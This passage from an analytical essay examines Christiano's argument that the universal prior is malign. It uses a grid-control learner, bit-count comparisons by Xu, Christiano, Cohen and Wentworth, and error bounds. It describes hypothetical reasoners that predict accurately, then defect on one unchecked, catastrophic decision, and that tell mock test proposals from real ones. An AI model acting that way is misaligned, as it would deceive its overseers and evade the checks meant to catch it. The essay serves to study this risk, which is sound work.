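To steer the learner, the reasoners must also know which ratings to send through their channel. In Christiano's account, they simulate other universes and look for people who rely on a universal prior, especially a version that gives the reasoners' own universe a high weight. They choose data streams by how much they would gain from each, and send those through their channels. If they ran programs at random and broadcast the results, they would predict about as well as the universal prior itself. By leaving out streams that no one uses to make decisions, such as readings from inside a star, they can predict the rest better.

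The simulations may require a great deal of computing power. The engineer's ratings reflect a bout of flu and a blackout, so the reasoners might have to reproduce the history of one region in fine detail, and they could use that computing power for things they value more. Xu and Christiano reply that the amount of computation is largely fixed, since one simulation can supply many channels and the results may be useful against many learners. Some universes also have far more computing power than others, and the argument still holds if only those with the most take part. Christiano regarded the need to reproduce history exactly as the most serious part of this objection. He allowed that it might make the true universal prior harmless once someone conditions it on real data. It would protect a learner that only reasons about the prior less, because such a learner can't check whether a simulated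 history is exact any better than the simulators can.

A civilisation can also use fewer resources by leaving the decision to chance. If it makes the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent, it uses a hundredth of the resources on average, and its programs lose about seven bits' worth of weight. Cohen thought this saved nothing, since a buyer who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1 per cent. The expected price falls to $1, but the buyer then has only a 1 per cent chance of getting the shoes.

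Christiano answered that influence doesn't shrink in proportion to weight. If the reasoners' programs outweigh the intended model by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9 per cent of the learner's belief. If they act only half the time, the ratio falls to 500 to 1 and their share to 99.8 per cent. His answer is correct for reasoners who start far ahead, but if they start with the same weight as the intended model, acting half the time cuts their share from a half to a third.

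The grid learner complicates this because the engineer rates particular proposals, which every candidate program can read. A program that runs another universe would have to put the proposals somewhere the reasoners in it could find them, or the reasoners would have to simulate the learner to predict its proposals. Christiano expected this input channel to raise the same issues as an output channel and to change little, though he said he had thought about it less.

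*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* includes a version by Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, in which the reasoners build and run a trillion full-scale reconstructions of the learner's world. Each contains hidden nanobots that can interfere at a crucial moment. After interfering in one copy, the reasoners can stop it and start again from an untouched one. They hardly need to think about output tapes, because a bridge rule that finds the engineer's keyboard in the real world could also find the same keyboard in a reconstruction. This requires far more building than writing 100,000 ratings into a row of flashes, and a program must still single out one of the reconstructions.

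### Defecting, and competing with others who would

Cohen argued that a false prediction would be suicidal for the simulated reasoners. If they believe they exist only while their program predicts correctly, sending an approval that the engineer would never give may end their world. Most of their fellow citizens would rather keep the simulation running than risk it to control its last bit of output. Cohen guessed that 31 in 32 of the civilisations that tried to influence their output would be doing so to survive.

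Christiano thought this misdescribed the situation, because the user reasons about the programs without running them and so has nothing to switch off. Reasoners who make a false forecast lose their influence over that user's later predictions. He suspected that some of them would keep sending accurate data indefinitely, but expected most to have an agenda and eventually use their influence to advance it. They could gain a great deal by doing so. In one of Xu's examples, people are deciding which program to write and run next, and the reasoners could get them to write one that brings the reasoners themselves into existence. New control software for an electricity grid, installed overnight, might give them a similar opportunity.

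If many civilisations try to steer the learner, their efforts might cancel out. For each one that wants the engineer's learner to approve the software, another may want it to refuse, and if they all foresee this, none will try. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, and that few civilisations will care about any one decision. Even 100 equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, and each would expect a hundredth of the resources at stake. They might also form a coalition through acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate keep to a bargain because each can predict what the other would do. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, such a bargain may be hard to reach, since civilisations in computable universes may not be able to reason about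 one another well enough.

Malign hypotheses would still spoil the learner's predictions even if they cancelled each other out. If they hold 99 per cent of the weight, split evenly between approval and rejection, and the intended model holds the remaining 1 per cent and correctly predicts rejection, the learner gives rejection a probability of 50.5 per cent. The engineer's opinion then has almost no effect on the forecast.

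A related objection is that so many competitors would leave each civilisation with too little influence to be worth the effort. Christiano replied that while few civilisations are manipulating the prior, a newcomer can gain a great deal, so more will join. They stop joining once each one's share of the influence is small, and by then manipulators already hold most of the prior's weight. This argument holds if joining takes few resources. If it takes as many resources as reconstructing a region's history might, civilisations could stop joining much sooner.

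### If nobody uses such a prior

The simulated reasoners' effort is pointless unless somebody acts on a universal prior. Xu notes that human reasoning is evidence about how reasoners elsewhere will think. If people decide that the prior is too dangerous to rely on, other civilisations may decide the same. The simulated reasoners would then have no decisions to influence, and so no reason to attack.

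That outcome looks unstable. If nobody attacked the prior, it would be safe to use, but once people started using it, there would again be a reason to attack it. Xu adds that the inhabitants of some universes may never notice the danger or may fail to coordinate. In a universe with enormous computing power, people might start using a close approximation of the prior to make decisions as soon as somebody thought of it.

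The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist takes the objection further in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The exact prior is uncomputable, so reasoners can search only for people who use some practical substitute. Anyone designing such a substitute will want answers soon, and so will favour fast programs. A program that simulates an entire universe, including irrelevant galaxies, before it outputs a rating is about as slow as a program can be. On this view, the reasoners have hardly any influence over the methods people use, even though they do influence the exact prior.

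The essay also identifies a timing problem in the reasoners' simulations. If they simulate a universe in which someone runs a method like the universal prior, that method will run the program containing the reasoners. Their simulation therefore contains a copy of their own universe, which runs far more slowly than the original. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the program's output matters, the reasoners are long past that moment and can no longer change what they did. They might avoid this problem by inferring what will happen without simulating every step. But to decide which output they prefer, they would have to forecast the user's world over what is probably a very long period.

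One commenter replied that forecasts of this kind are common. An expert on a panel of ten advising a government can guess which signals of competence officials look for and where the other nine are weak, and use those guesses to win more trust than the advice deserves. The expert doesn't need to practise on a duplicate government and panel. The commenter also disputed that practical reasoners always favour speed, since physicists accept theories whose consequences take immense effort to calculate.

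The panel example shows that a reasoner can sometimes steer a process without reproducing it. It is weaker evidence that beings in another universe could do so, because the expert has met officials before and will find out which advice they took, while the reasoners never learn whether their broadcasts had any effect. The point about physics seems more damaging to nostalgebraist's objection. Christiano was concerned with systems that reason abstractly about a universal prior, much as a physicist reasons about a star without simulating every atom. If a grid learner forecast ratings by estimating what such a prior would predict, it could give weight to a very slow universe without running it.

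## How much weight malign hypotheses receive

Even if reasoners in some simple universe do everything Christiano describes, whether they steer the grid learner depends on how many bits it takes to specify them. Their program and the intended model make the same predictions for the engineer's first 100,000 ratings, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths.

A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* complained that verbal arguments can't settle how much weight malign hypotheses receive, because that is a question of quantity. The reviewer wanted the paper to at least try to estimate how many universes full of reasoners there are among programs up to a given length, and how many users of the prior there are among programs up to some other length. The few numbers that exist are guesses, but listing them together is still useful because some matter far more than others.

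### What each program has to specify

The intended model has to specify our universe's laws and starting conditions, which takes U bits, and a bridge rule that finds the engineer's ratings in that universe, which takes B bits. A malign program also has to specify a universe, which takes V bits, and an output channel, which takes C bits.

The malign program's weight also depends on what the inhabitants of that universe decide. If only one civilisation in a hundred tries to influence universal priors, that adds about 7 bits to the program's effective length. Let T be the number of bits added by the chance that a civilisation tries this and eventually defects. The reasoners must also pick this engineer's ratings to imitate. If they choose at random among N equally attractive streams of data, that adds another log₂ N bits.

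| What has to be specified | Intended model | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A universe | U | V |
| Where to read the ratings | B | C |
| That reasoners try, and defect | – | T |
| That they pick this engineer | – | log₂ N |

The malign program is shorter if V + C + T + log₂ N is less than U + B.

Christiano supposes that the fraction of output rules is 2^−1000 for a camera on Earth and 2^−600 for high-energy events, which gives B = 1,000 and C = 600 in the ledger. If the two universes also take equally many bits and one civilisation in a hundred tries to influence the prior, the comparison is between 1,000 bits and 607 + log₂ N bits, where N is the number of streams the reasoners can choose from. The malign program then gets more weight unless N exceeds 2^393, or roughly 10^118.

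Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's essay, also puts the malign advantage in the second row of the table. She attributes it to simpler bridge rules, since the reasoners can choose the simplest channel they control. She argues that if a learner's hypotheses needed no bridge rules, some would still be malign, but the malign ones would lose their "astronomical" advantage. Christiano agreed that this would remove one advantage, but thought the reasoners would keep another, their freedom to concentrate on influential learners.

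*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a similar comparison by Wei Dai, based on his scenario of full-scale reconstructions. Both universes have the same laws, so the laws don't affect the comparison. That leaves our starting conditions and a pointer to the learner's planet to be compared with the reasoners' starting conditions and a pointer to a reconstruction of that planet.

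A trillion reconstructions together get only as much weight as a single reconstruction that needs no singling out, because specifying one of a trillion takes 40 bits, which cuts the weight of each to a trillionth. Cole Wyeth, who wrote the essay, likewise told a commenter that a trillion simulations don't get a trillion times the weight of one. Extra copies add weight to malign hypotheses only if they make it more likely that a simple pointer lands on one of them.

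### What the reasoners save by being selective

The analysis so far assumes that log₂ N is fairly small, which needs justification. Suppose the reasoners ran random programs and broadcast every output without selection. Their chance of broadcasting the engineer's ratings would be about 2^−(U+B), the weight of the intended model. Specifying this stream would then take U + B bits, making the malign program V + C + T + U + B bits long. The intended model also needs the U + B bits for our universe and the engineer's desk, so the malign program would be longer by V + C + T bits.

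Early in his 2016 essay, Christiano observes that specifying a camera's location takes many bits, and he takes this as a sign that a shorter rival hypothesis could exist. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) accuse him of overlooking that beings who sample a random important world must also sample a location inside it. They argue that the more complicated the right location is, the less likely these beings are to pick it.

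A critic raised much the same worry in 2018, arguing that the bits for finding the data make up nearly all of the intended model's length, so Christiano's argument depends on a large difference in how many bits the two sides need for this. Christiano replied that the reasoners can use whichever channel is least awkward, that they know a good deal about which universal prior their target uses, and that they can focus on important decisions without the program having to define "important". The choice of channel only keeps C low, so any real asymmetry has to come from the other two advantages.

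The reasoners' knowledge of the prior leads to the anthropic update. They infer that if they matter to anyone outside their universe, it is to people who use a universal prior that favours the reasoners' universe. They can therefore ignore every stream that nobody feeds into such a prior. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that plain Solomonoff induction can't make this update on its own. Its prior spreads weight over all computable streams, including readings from inside a star, and its definition doesn't favour the streams that someone is using for prediction.

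Importance weighting narrows the set of streams further, because the reasoners concentrate on those that feed consequential decisions. Christiano's example is a camera that a robot uses to make decisions, which is no simpler than any other place on Earth but matters more. The prior gives the camera no extra weight for its importance, while the reasoners would single it out.

Each time the reasoners discard half of the remaining weight of candidate streams, they save a bit. If the anthropic update saves A bits and importance weighting saves another W, picking the engineer's stream costs U + B − A − W instead of U + B. The malign program is then shorter than the intended model exactly when

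A + W > V + C + T.

This also resolves a dispute between Cohen and Christiano about how to do the calculation. Cohen wanted to cancel the bits for the camera on both sides and compare what was left. Christiano preferred to count the predictions worth influencing, because he found it awkward to treat a small number, log₂ N, as the difference between two enormous ones. The two methods give the same answer because log₂ N equals U + B − A − W. The cancellation that Cohen and Hutter insist on is therefore correct, but it doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which depends on the savings.

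Picking fewer targets increases the reasoners' savings only if the streams they drop are ones that no one acts on. Cohen considered the case where they drop all but one in 128 of the important streams. They would save 7 bits on each stream they kept, but the engineer's stream would have a 99 per cent chance of being dropped. If different civilisations kept different streams, about one in 128 would still choose the engineer's, but counting only those civilisations would take 7 bits and cancel the saving.

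### The published guesses

Xu estimates V + C from Conway's Game of Life. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language, and a friend of Xu's thought the 6-byte version contained only about 4 bytes of information. Xu guesses that a starting pattern able to produce intelligent life would fit in an 8-by-8 grid, which takes 8 bytes to describe. An output channel such as "read this cell every so many ticks" might take 2 more. Xu rounds the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

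The guess about the starting pattern is the weakest of these. Xu supports it with a 10-cell pattern in the Game of Life that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern in a related game that copies itself, but neither pattern is anywhere near intelligent.

Christiano's guess is much lower. He thought specifying the whole malign part of the prior might take only a few tens of bits, and found it plausible that this part has more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight that remains after excluding programs that do nothing interesting. That would put V + C + T at no more than 20 or 30 bits.

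Christiano's examples, a civilisation that acts one time in a hundred and one that acts one time in a thousand, give 7 and 10 bits respectively for T alone.

Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given civilisation, so the saving A is between 20 and 30 bits. Xu also guesses, meaning to be conservative, that one decision in a thousand is important, so the saving W is 10 bits. Christiano once gave the example of one string in a quadrillion being worth influencing, which would save about 50 bits.

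The table combines these guesses. Xu's figures leave out the penalty for trying, so the first two rows add 7 bits to them. Christiano's figures already include it.

| Cost of the reasoners, V + C + T | Savings, A + W | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|
| 135 bits (Xu's 16 bytes) | 40 bits | Intended model, by 95 bits |
| 87 bits (Xu's 10 bytes) | 40 bits | Intended model, by 47 bits |
| 30 bits (Christiano) | 30 bits | Neither |
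| 30 bits (Christiano) | 40 bits | Malign hypothesis, by 10 bits |
| 20 bits (Christiano) | 50 bits | Malign hypothesis, by 30 bits |

The learner gives the engineer's approval of the new software a probability of about 1 in 10^29 in the first row of the table and one half in the third. Another 10 bits of savings, in the fourth row, raise this to 99.9 per cent. Christiano told Kosoy that safeguards such as confidence thresholds stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so they need the true hypothesis to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones. The guesses in the table differ by four times that much.

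Xu concludes that reasoners quite likely control a non-trivial share of the prior once it is used for an important decision. Xu's own numbers don't support this, because even the universe with the shortest description takes about twice as many bits to specify as the reasoners save.

But this is weak evidence against the conclusion, since Xu's estimates of the savings are probably too low. They compare universes only with other universes and decisions only with other decisions, so they leave out the bits that reasoners save within a universe by ignoring places where no one is collecting data for a decision. Christiano's figures for cameras and high-energy events imply much larger savings. If finding the camera takes 1,000 bits and choosing among the reasoners' trillion targets takes 40, the reasoners save at least 960 bits.

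Xu also suggests that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information (about 8 million bits), including the fact that someone is using the prior on a particular machine for something important. Specifying a universe with reasoners would then take only a tiny part of the length that any surviving program must have. Xu admits that this argument takes things in the wrong order. The comparison is also weaker than it seems, because most of the megabyte consists of other details, such as which week the engineer had flu. The intended model has to account for those details and the reasoners have to reproduce them, so they give neither an advantage. The reasoners save length only on the part that follows from somebody using the prior for something important.

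### Counting the same bits twice

Some of the guesses overlap. Christiano's one string in a quadrillion and Xu's one decision in a thousand both estimate how rare important data are, so adding 50 bits to 10 would count some of the same rarity twice. Xu's 16 bytes already include an output channel, so a separate entry for the channel would also count it twice. Both use the range "one in a million to one in a billion", but for different quantities. Christiano uses it for the weight of the whole malign part, which counts against the malign hypotheses, while Xu uses it for the share of universes with a suitable prior, which counts in their favor.

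The choice of reference machine causes a subtler problem. Xu uses the 6-byte version of the Game of Life, arguing that reasoners will concentrate on machines that give their own universe a short description. The same concentration also produces the 20 to 30 bits of the anthropic update. Counting both is legitimate only for a learner whose machine is among the favoured ones. A civilisation in the Game of Life would ignore a learner that used some other machine. That learner would have to worry about whichever universe its own machine could describe briefly. Nobody has shown that every reasonable machine can describe some inhabited universe in as few as 16 bytes.

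The choice of machine can also outweigh everything else in the table. The rules for the Game of Life take 48 bits in one language and 768 in another, a difference of 720 bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of universal machine a big open question in its field, with no answer in sight.

Xu mentions one possible gain not counted above. Reasoners who take over a universe through its prior could use that universe to influence other priors, and so take over more universes. Xu thinks this might matter a great deal or not at all. Weight falls so steeply with length that a few more universes of ordinary complexity would add little to the weight the simplest one already has.

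### A program that samples important data directly

So far the reasoners have been compared only with the intended model, not with Cohen's other rival, a program that selects important data without any reasoners. Cohen and Hutter ask why the learner shouldn't prefer a program that samples directly from whatever distribution over important worlds the reasoners sample from.

The comparison is between three explanations of a record of human actions. In the grid case, the intended model specifies how our universe works and where the engineer's ratings are in it. A second program, which can be called the direct sampler, defines what makes a world important and exploitable, then specifies which of those worlds is ours and where the ratings are in it. The malign hypothesis replaces that definition with a universe of intelligent beings who happen to be broadcasting samples from important and exploitable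 worlds. Like the direct sampler, it must then specify which of those worlds is ours and where the ratings are in it.

Like the reasoners, the direct sampler ignores unimportant data, but it never defects. If its definition of importance takes D bits, its total is D + log₂ N, compared with V + C + T + log₂ N for the malign hypothesis. The log₂ N bits for picking the engineer cancel again, as do all the bits saved, so the comparison is between D and V + C + T.

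A calculation in Christiano's original essay shows why this rival matters so much. Let q(x) be the probability that a stream drawn at random from those feeding important decisions begins with x. Reasoners who can simulate these streams and broadcast a random draw from them contribute 2^−k × q(x) to the prior's weight for x, where k = V + C + T. Let h(x) be the combined weight that all honest programs give to x. No distribution can predict draws from q better, on average, than q itself does, so

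average of log₂ h(x) ≤ average of log₂ q(x),

where both averages are over streams drawn from q. On average, then, the honest programs can lead the reasoners by at most k bits, however long the streams are. If k is 30, the honest side's lead is at most about a billion to one in a typical case. To get a lead at all, the honest programs have to favour important streams nearly as strongly as q does. A direct sampler does precisely this. With one in the prior, h(x) is at least 2^−D × q(x), and the honest side leads by at least k − D bits for every stream, provided D is smaller than k.

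Cohen and Hutter give several reasons to think that the direct sampler is shorter. Intelligent beings will broadcast something only if they are undeterred by the scheme's apparent futility, the resources it takes and the impossibility of checking whether it worked. Each of these requirements makes T larger. They add that if the malign explanation were the simplest one for the engineer's ratings, people should likewise believe that some demon has been feeding them everything they have ever observed.

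The requirements about motive are a fair reason to increase T, though T would have to be very large to decide the matter by itself. Cohen and Hutter's claim that the direct sampler is "much simpler" is weaker, because they don't count any bits. The malign hypothesis's program doesn't contain a definition of importance, because the beings work out for themselves what is important. It is therefore not just the direct sampler with an unnecessary layer on top, as the three-way comparison suggests, and either program could be the shorter one.

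### Can importance be defined in fewer bits than a universe?

Christiano anticipated a rival of this kind in the 2018 exchange. He said a realistic intended model would probably also search for important data that people use the prior to forecast, and that it would need to specify this search in very few bits to compete.

He doubted that the direct sampler could, since it would have to describe a universal prior within that same prior. Even a simple interpreter, a program that runs other programs written in its own language, is much longer than the simplest universes written in that language. The direct sampler needs something like an interpreter, a way to recognise decision-makers in the worlds it runs, and a measure of how much each decision matters, whereas a universe needs only a few rules and a starting pattern.

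In another 2018 discussion, a commenter argued that if predicting a certain stream is so useful, there must be a simple reason why, and that this reason should provide a short way to generate the stream without any agents. Christiano asked in reply how many bits it would take to specify that people's predictions about a stream, made with a particular universal prior, are very important. He thought a program that spelled out the prior would already be too long to compete, because it would have to specify one language out of so many. It would need to refer instead to whichever prior the people in its world actually use. He agreed that the whole question depends on constants.

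The measure of importance is also likely to need a long description. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers such a measure as a possible safeguard and finds that a good one requires knowing in advance which parts of the universe matter. If the measure is wrong, aliens can exploit the error, for instance by building a replica of Earth and giving it control of a region that the measure overvalues. A direct sampler with a short, crude definition of importance could therefore output data that reasoners had staged for it.

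Cohen replied that the reasoners face the same overhead. Advanced civilisations arise only in universes that can support very large computations. A universe whose rules make computing difficult probably also makes life difficult, so worlds that produce simple computations should be at least as common as worlds that produce simple life. He counted "the universal prior, restricted to strings that matter to decision-makers" as a simple computation. He argued that since Christiano can explain that restriction in a sentence, it should also have a fairly short program.

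That last step is doubtful. A sentence about decisions can be short because its readers already know what decisions are, and the intended model can also be described in one sentence.

Wyeth's essay contains a better argument for the honest side. In the reasoners' universe, intelligent life eventually spreads everywhere, so a program that already describes that universe should need few extra bits to pick out what intelligence is. An honest program could include the same universe only to get this definition, then use it to find inhabited planets and the predictors on them. Its length would be V plus the bits for extracting and applying the definition. Wyeth concludes that the bits for finding an intelligent observer can't greatly exceed those for the reasoners' physics. This limits the malign advantage however small V turns out to be. But the limit is loose if extracting and applying the definition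 takes many bits, and it may take a good deal of code to identify intelligence in our universe using a definition drawn from a very different one.

### Cohen's estimates

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Cohen gave numerical estimates for his side of the comparison. With each estimate, he gave a range that he was 50 per cent confident would contain his revised estimate if he spent an hour thinking it through.

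| What has to happen | Estimate, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not started its output yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to broadcast important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They defect | 5 | 1–12 |
| All of the above | 96 | |
| A direct program for important streams | 30 | 18–100 |

On these estimates the direct sampler leads by 66 bits, and the reasoners control practically nothing.

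Christiano thought that the first three rows described a malign program that was more complex than necessary. He proposed one that searches many possible worlds for a pattern that a civilisation could produce on purpose and then reads its bits from there. The reasoners would try to produce whatever pattern the simplest such search would find. He could hardly imagine a search for important predictions that didn't have an obviously simpler counterpart of this kind.

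Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. But he pointed out that such a program also has to combine the signals it finds, or decide which takes precedence, and turn their physical form into a string of bits. His very preliminary view was that a search for deliberate signals and a search for important data streams would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He added that searching for a narrower category doesn't necessarily take more bits. For example, "scan for primes" is probably a shorter instruction than "scan for numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime has fewer than six factors.

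Suppose that the search for deliberate signals takes 20 bits, 10 fewer than Cohen's 30-bit direct program. The reasoners' decisions to broadcast and to defect add 15 and 5 bits, which brings the malign program to 40. The direct program is then 10 bits shorter and gets about 1,000 times as much weight. But Christiano argued that his search could largely avoid the bits for the decision to broadcast, because most of the patterns it found would come from civilisations that had already made that decision. Without those 15 bits, the malign program takes 25 and gets 32 times as much weight as the direct one.

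Changing this one entry raises the learner's probability that the engineer would approve the software from near zero to about 97 per cent. Cohen's range for the direct program, 18 to 100 bits, is wide enough to produce either result.

The two men agreed that if it takes fewer bits to specify a signal that reasoners control than to specify an important prediction, the reasoners control nearly every important prediction that anyone makes with the prior. They also agreed that if it takes more bits, the reasoners might capture a few predictions, but too few to worry about. They disagreed about whether V + C + T is smaller than D, and neither quantity depends on the engineer or the grid.

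## Whether more human feedback removes malign hypotheses

Feedback eliminates programs that make false forecasts, though it can't make any program shorter. A theorem about universal priors limits how much error a learner can make while those programs are being eliminated. If that limit protected the grid learner from malign hypotheses, it would hardly matter whether specifying a universe of reasoners takes fewer bits than defining importance.

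### A limit on total error

The theorem measures error by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome loses log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is 0 bits if p was 100 per cent, 1 bit if it was 50 per cent, and about 6.6 bits if it was 1 per cent.

Suppose a program of K bits gives the true probabilities μ of the engineer's ratings. The universal prior includes this program with weight 2^(−K), so for every string of ratings x

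M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x), and therefore log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/μ(x)) + K.

The learner's total loss is log₂(1/M(x)), because the probabilities of successive ratings multiply and so their logarithms add. This loss is at most K bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start, no matter how long the record grows.

If the circumstances fully determine the engineer's ratings, the true program loses nothing, and the learner's total loss is at most K bits. Whenever the learner favours the wrong rating, it gives the right one a probability below one half and loses more than 1 bit, so this can happen at most K times. The same limit follows from the weights, because each such mistake eliminates more than half of the remaining weight, and K such mistakes would leave less than the true program's own 2^(−K), which is never eliminated.

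If K is 1,000, the learner favours the wrong rating at most 1,000 times, which is 1 per cent of the engineer's 100,000 ratings. The limit would be the same for a billion ratings. The learner can assign 99 per cent probability to the wrong rating at most 150 times. In Rathmanner and Hutter's form of the limit, the probabilities that the learner assigns to wrong ratings add up to at most K ln 2, or about 693, over all time.

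The proof assumes nothing about the other programs in the prior, so the limit holds even if malign hypotheses start far ahead. Suppose they have 2^m times the intended model's weight, a lead of m bits, and every other program has dropped out. They can then make the learner favour the wrong rating only about m times, by the same halving argument. Christiano's figures for cameras and high-energy events imply a lead of 400 bits, which allows about 400 mistakes. To cause that many, the reasoners would have to take turns, with a little over half of the remaining weight defecting each time.

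If the engineer's ratings are partly random, reasoners could instead bias their forecasts slightly. Suppose the engineer approves half of a class of proposals at random, and the reasoners forecast 60 per cent. They would lose about 0.03 bits per rating on average, so a ten-bit lead would last about 340 ratings.

### Wentworth's argument from large data

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued from this guarantee in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu had granted that reasoners can't predict well in every possible world, but thought they could specialise in the worlds they want to influence. Wentworth replied that specialising doesn't help them, because in the limit of large data no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world. Reasoners who deviate from the truth in any world lose their influence there, which leaves them "zero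 degrees of freedom". He concluded that the malign hypotheses must go away if the designers supply enough data before asking the learner for any output.

In the limit, this is correct even for reasoners who plan to defect only once. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a stronger convergence result, which covers the learner's probabilities for the entire future as well as for the next rating. For deterministic programs, this happens because each program either matches the engineer forever or makes its first mistake at some rating. As the record grows, the total weight of the programs whose first mistake is still to come shrinks towards zero, while the true program keeps its weight of 2^(−K).

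But nobody can calculate how much data is enough, because the amount depends on an uncomputable constant, as Wentworth acknowledged. A short program can also specify an enormous number, so a program with a high weight may not make its first mistake until after more data than people could collect. Reasoners don't need to choose in advance when to make that mistake, since they can wait for a decision worth influencing.

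Wentworth inferred from the guarantee that the problem must arise in settings where the guarantee fails. If the world contains a predictor that uses the exact universal prior, or reacts to the predictor's forecasts, the prior may contain no true program, so no K limits the error. He gave the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a universal prior and whose later data depend on its own actions. He concluded that the prior is malign in particular environments, not in itself. Researchers already knew that the prior works badly in worlds that contain it, and he expected the malign hypotheses to disappear once they had solved that problem.

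### One mistake is enough

Christiano replied that the reasoners only need to recognise some important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback. They can then defect on those decisions and predict accurately everywhere else. He agreed that malign hypotheses wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from any mistake.

The grid learner shows how this can happen while the guarantee holds. Suppose the intended model takes 1,000 bits, the reasoners' program takes 990, and no other programs still fit the 100,000 ratings. The learner has already lost about 990 bits. It predicts with 99.9 per cent probability that the engineer would approve the new control software, and installs it. If someone then asks the engineer, who rejects the software, the learner loses another 10 bits and eliminates the reasoners' program. The total loss is 1,000 bits,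 which the theorem allows, and the learner predicts the engineer perfectly from then on.

If a learner has lost L bits so far and the true program is deterministic, that program's share of the surviving weight is 2^(−(K−L)). The theorem still permits K−L bits of error, so the more error it permits, the smaller the true program's share. A designer who knew K could subtract L to find how much error is still permitted. But K is uncomputable, and a long run of correct forecasts looks the same whether the remaining allowance is zero or ten bits.

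This example counts against Wentworth's diagnosis because it works even if the engineer never sees the forecasts and the world contains no second predictor. The record could come from an entirely computable world, and the reasoners would still get the one false forecast they want. Christiano added that someone who used mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior would be similarly vulnerable, even in a computable universe.

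Rathmanner and Hutter point out that limits on total error give no information about any particular forecast. For a deterministic sequence, they cite a result about the nth forecast alone, which puts the probability of error between 2^(−K(n)) and C × 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n, and C depends on how complex the sequence is. For a complex sequence, the upper limit does little to rule out the one mistake. If C were 2^1000, the upper limit for proposal 100,001 would exclude nothing, because that number takes only about 17 bits to specify and the limit would be far above 1.

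An odd consequence of the lower limit is that the learner gives a zero a higher probability after a million ones in a row than after 982,093, because "a million" is easier to describe. This applies to hard-coded exceptions but not to reasoners, who can choose when to deviate without extra code.

Rathmanner and Hutter also discuss a limit on future error given what the learner has already observed. Suppose a sequence repeats one picture of about a million bits. The limit on total error allows roughly a million mistakes, but once the learner has seen the picture, "print it again" is a short description of the rest of the sequence, so the limit on future mistakes is small. A long record of the engineer's ratings could similarly make the intended model much shorter to describe. But the limit on future mistakes also includes the bits needed to specify the record's length and an unspecified constant,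 so it can't guarantee no further mistakes. Rathmanner and Hutter note that an environment may supply a long, simple sequence and then suddenly change, and a hypothesis in which reasoners defect predicts such a change.

Nor does the theorem account for what a mistake costs. The most that follows is

total cost ≤ K × cost of the worst single mistake,

if a mistake means favouring the wrong rating. With K at 1,000 and a grid failure as the worst mistake, this guarantees only that there will be no more than 1,000 grid failures. For decisions such as moving a repair by a day, the same formula offers real protection, because a few hundred needless delays over the learner's lifetime would be tolerable. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* accordingly suggests research into planning methods that don't entirely trust the prior.

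### Late and missing ratings

The limit of K mistakes also assumes that the learner receives each rating before it makes the next forecast. The engineer handles about 1,700 proposals a month. If the ratings arrived only at the end of each month, a hypothesis could make hundreds of false forecasts before the first correction. The halving argument would then limit bad months, rather than bad forecasts, to K.

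Many copies of a learner create the same problem without any delay. If 100 regional grids use the same learner and consider the same software on the same night, all 100 may install it before any engineer objects. Christiano thought this was the more realistic form of the danger, in which a first wave of systems all receive the inputs that trigger catastrophe at about the same time.

The engineer never rates some proposals, because the learner drops those it expects the engineer to reject. If the engineer would have accepted a dropped proposal, the mistake never enters the sequence the theorem covers, so the learner could make any number of these mistakes with zero recorded loss. Asking the engineer before acting would supply the missing ratings, but each query takes the engineer's time, and the learner would need a way to decide when to ask.

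Wentworth accepted that feedback was a better way to frame the problem, but he thought its timing was secondary. He saw feedback as a source of information, so he thought the main question was whether people can tell which decision is correct. If they can, they can prepare examples of every relevant kind and train the system on them before it decides anything, so no catastrophe has to happen first. The difficulty arises when people can't judge a class of decisions that some reasoner in the prior can recognise, because nobody can then produce the training data.

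Christiano answered that people also have to find the inputs on which the system would misbehave. One way is adversarial training, in which designers search for these inputs in advance and correct the system on them. The other is to let the system run and correct it afterwards, which works only if no single mistake is catastrophic. If mistakes can be catastrophic and the search misses an input, the system may cause a catastrophe the first time that input occurs, even if people know exactly which decision they want.

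For prediction, Wentworth's condition is easy to meet, because the correct forecast is whatever the engineer would say, and the designers can ask. They could draw up 500 mock proposals to replace the control software and have the engineer rate them all. Christiano's condition is harder to meet, because reasoners who have simulated the region in detail may know which proposals are mock-ups and would then predict those ratings correctly. The exercise eliminates only the malign hypotheses whose reasoners can't tell mock proposals from real ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes a similar difficulty for AI systems in general, which it calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need a system to reject catastrophic options, but can't safely test directly whether it will.

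### Values that no rating can separate

When the learner uses the prior to interpret feedback, the theorem may give no protection even if every forecast is correct. It limits the loss on ratings, and two hypotheses that predict the same ratings have the same loss even if they attribute different values to the engineer.

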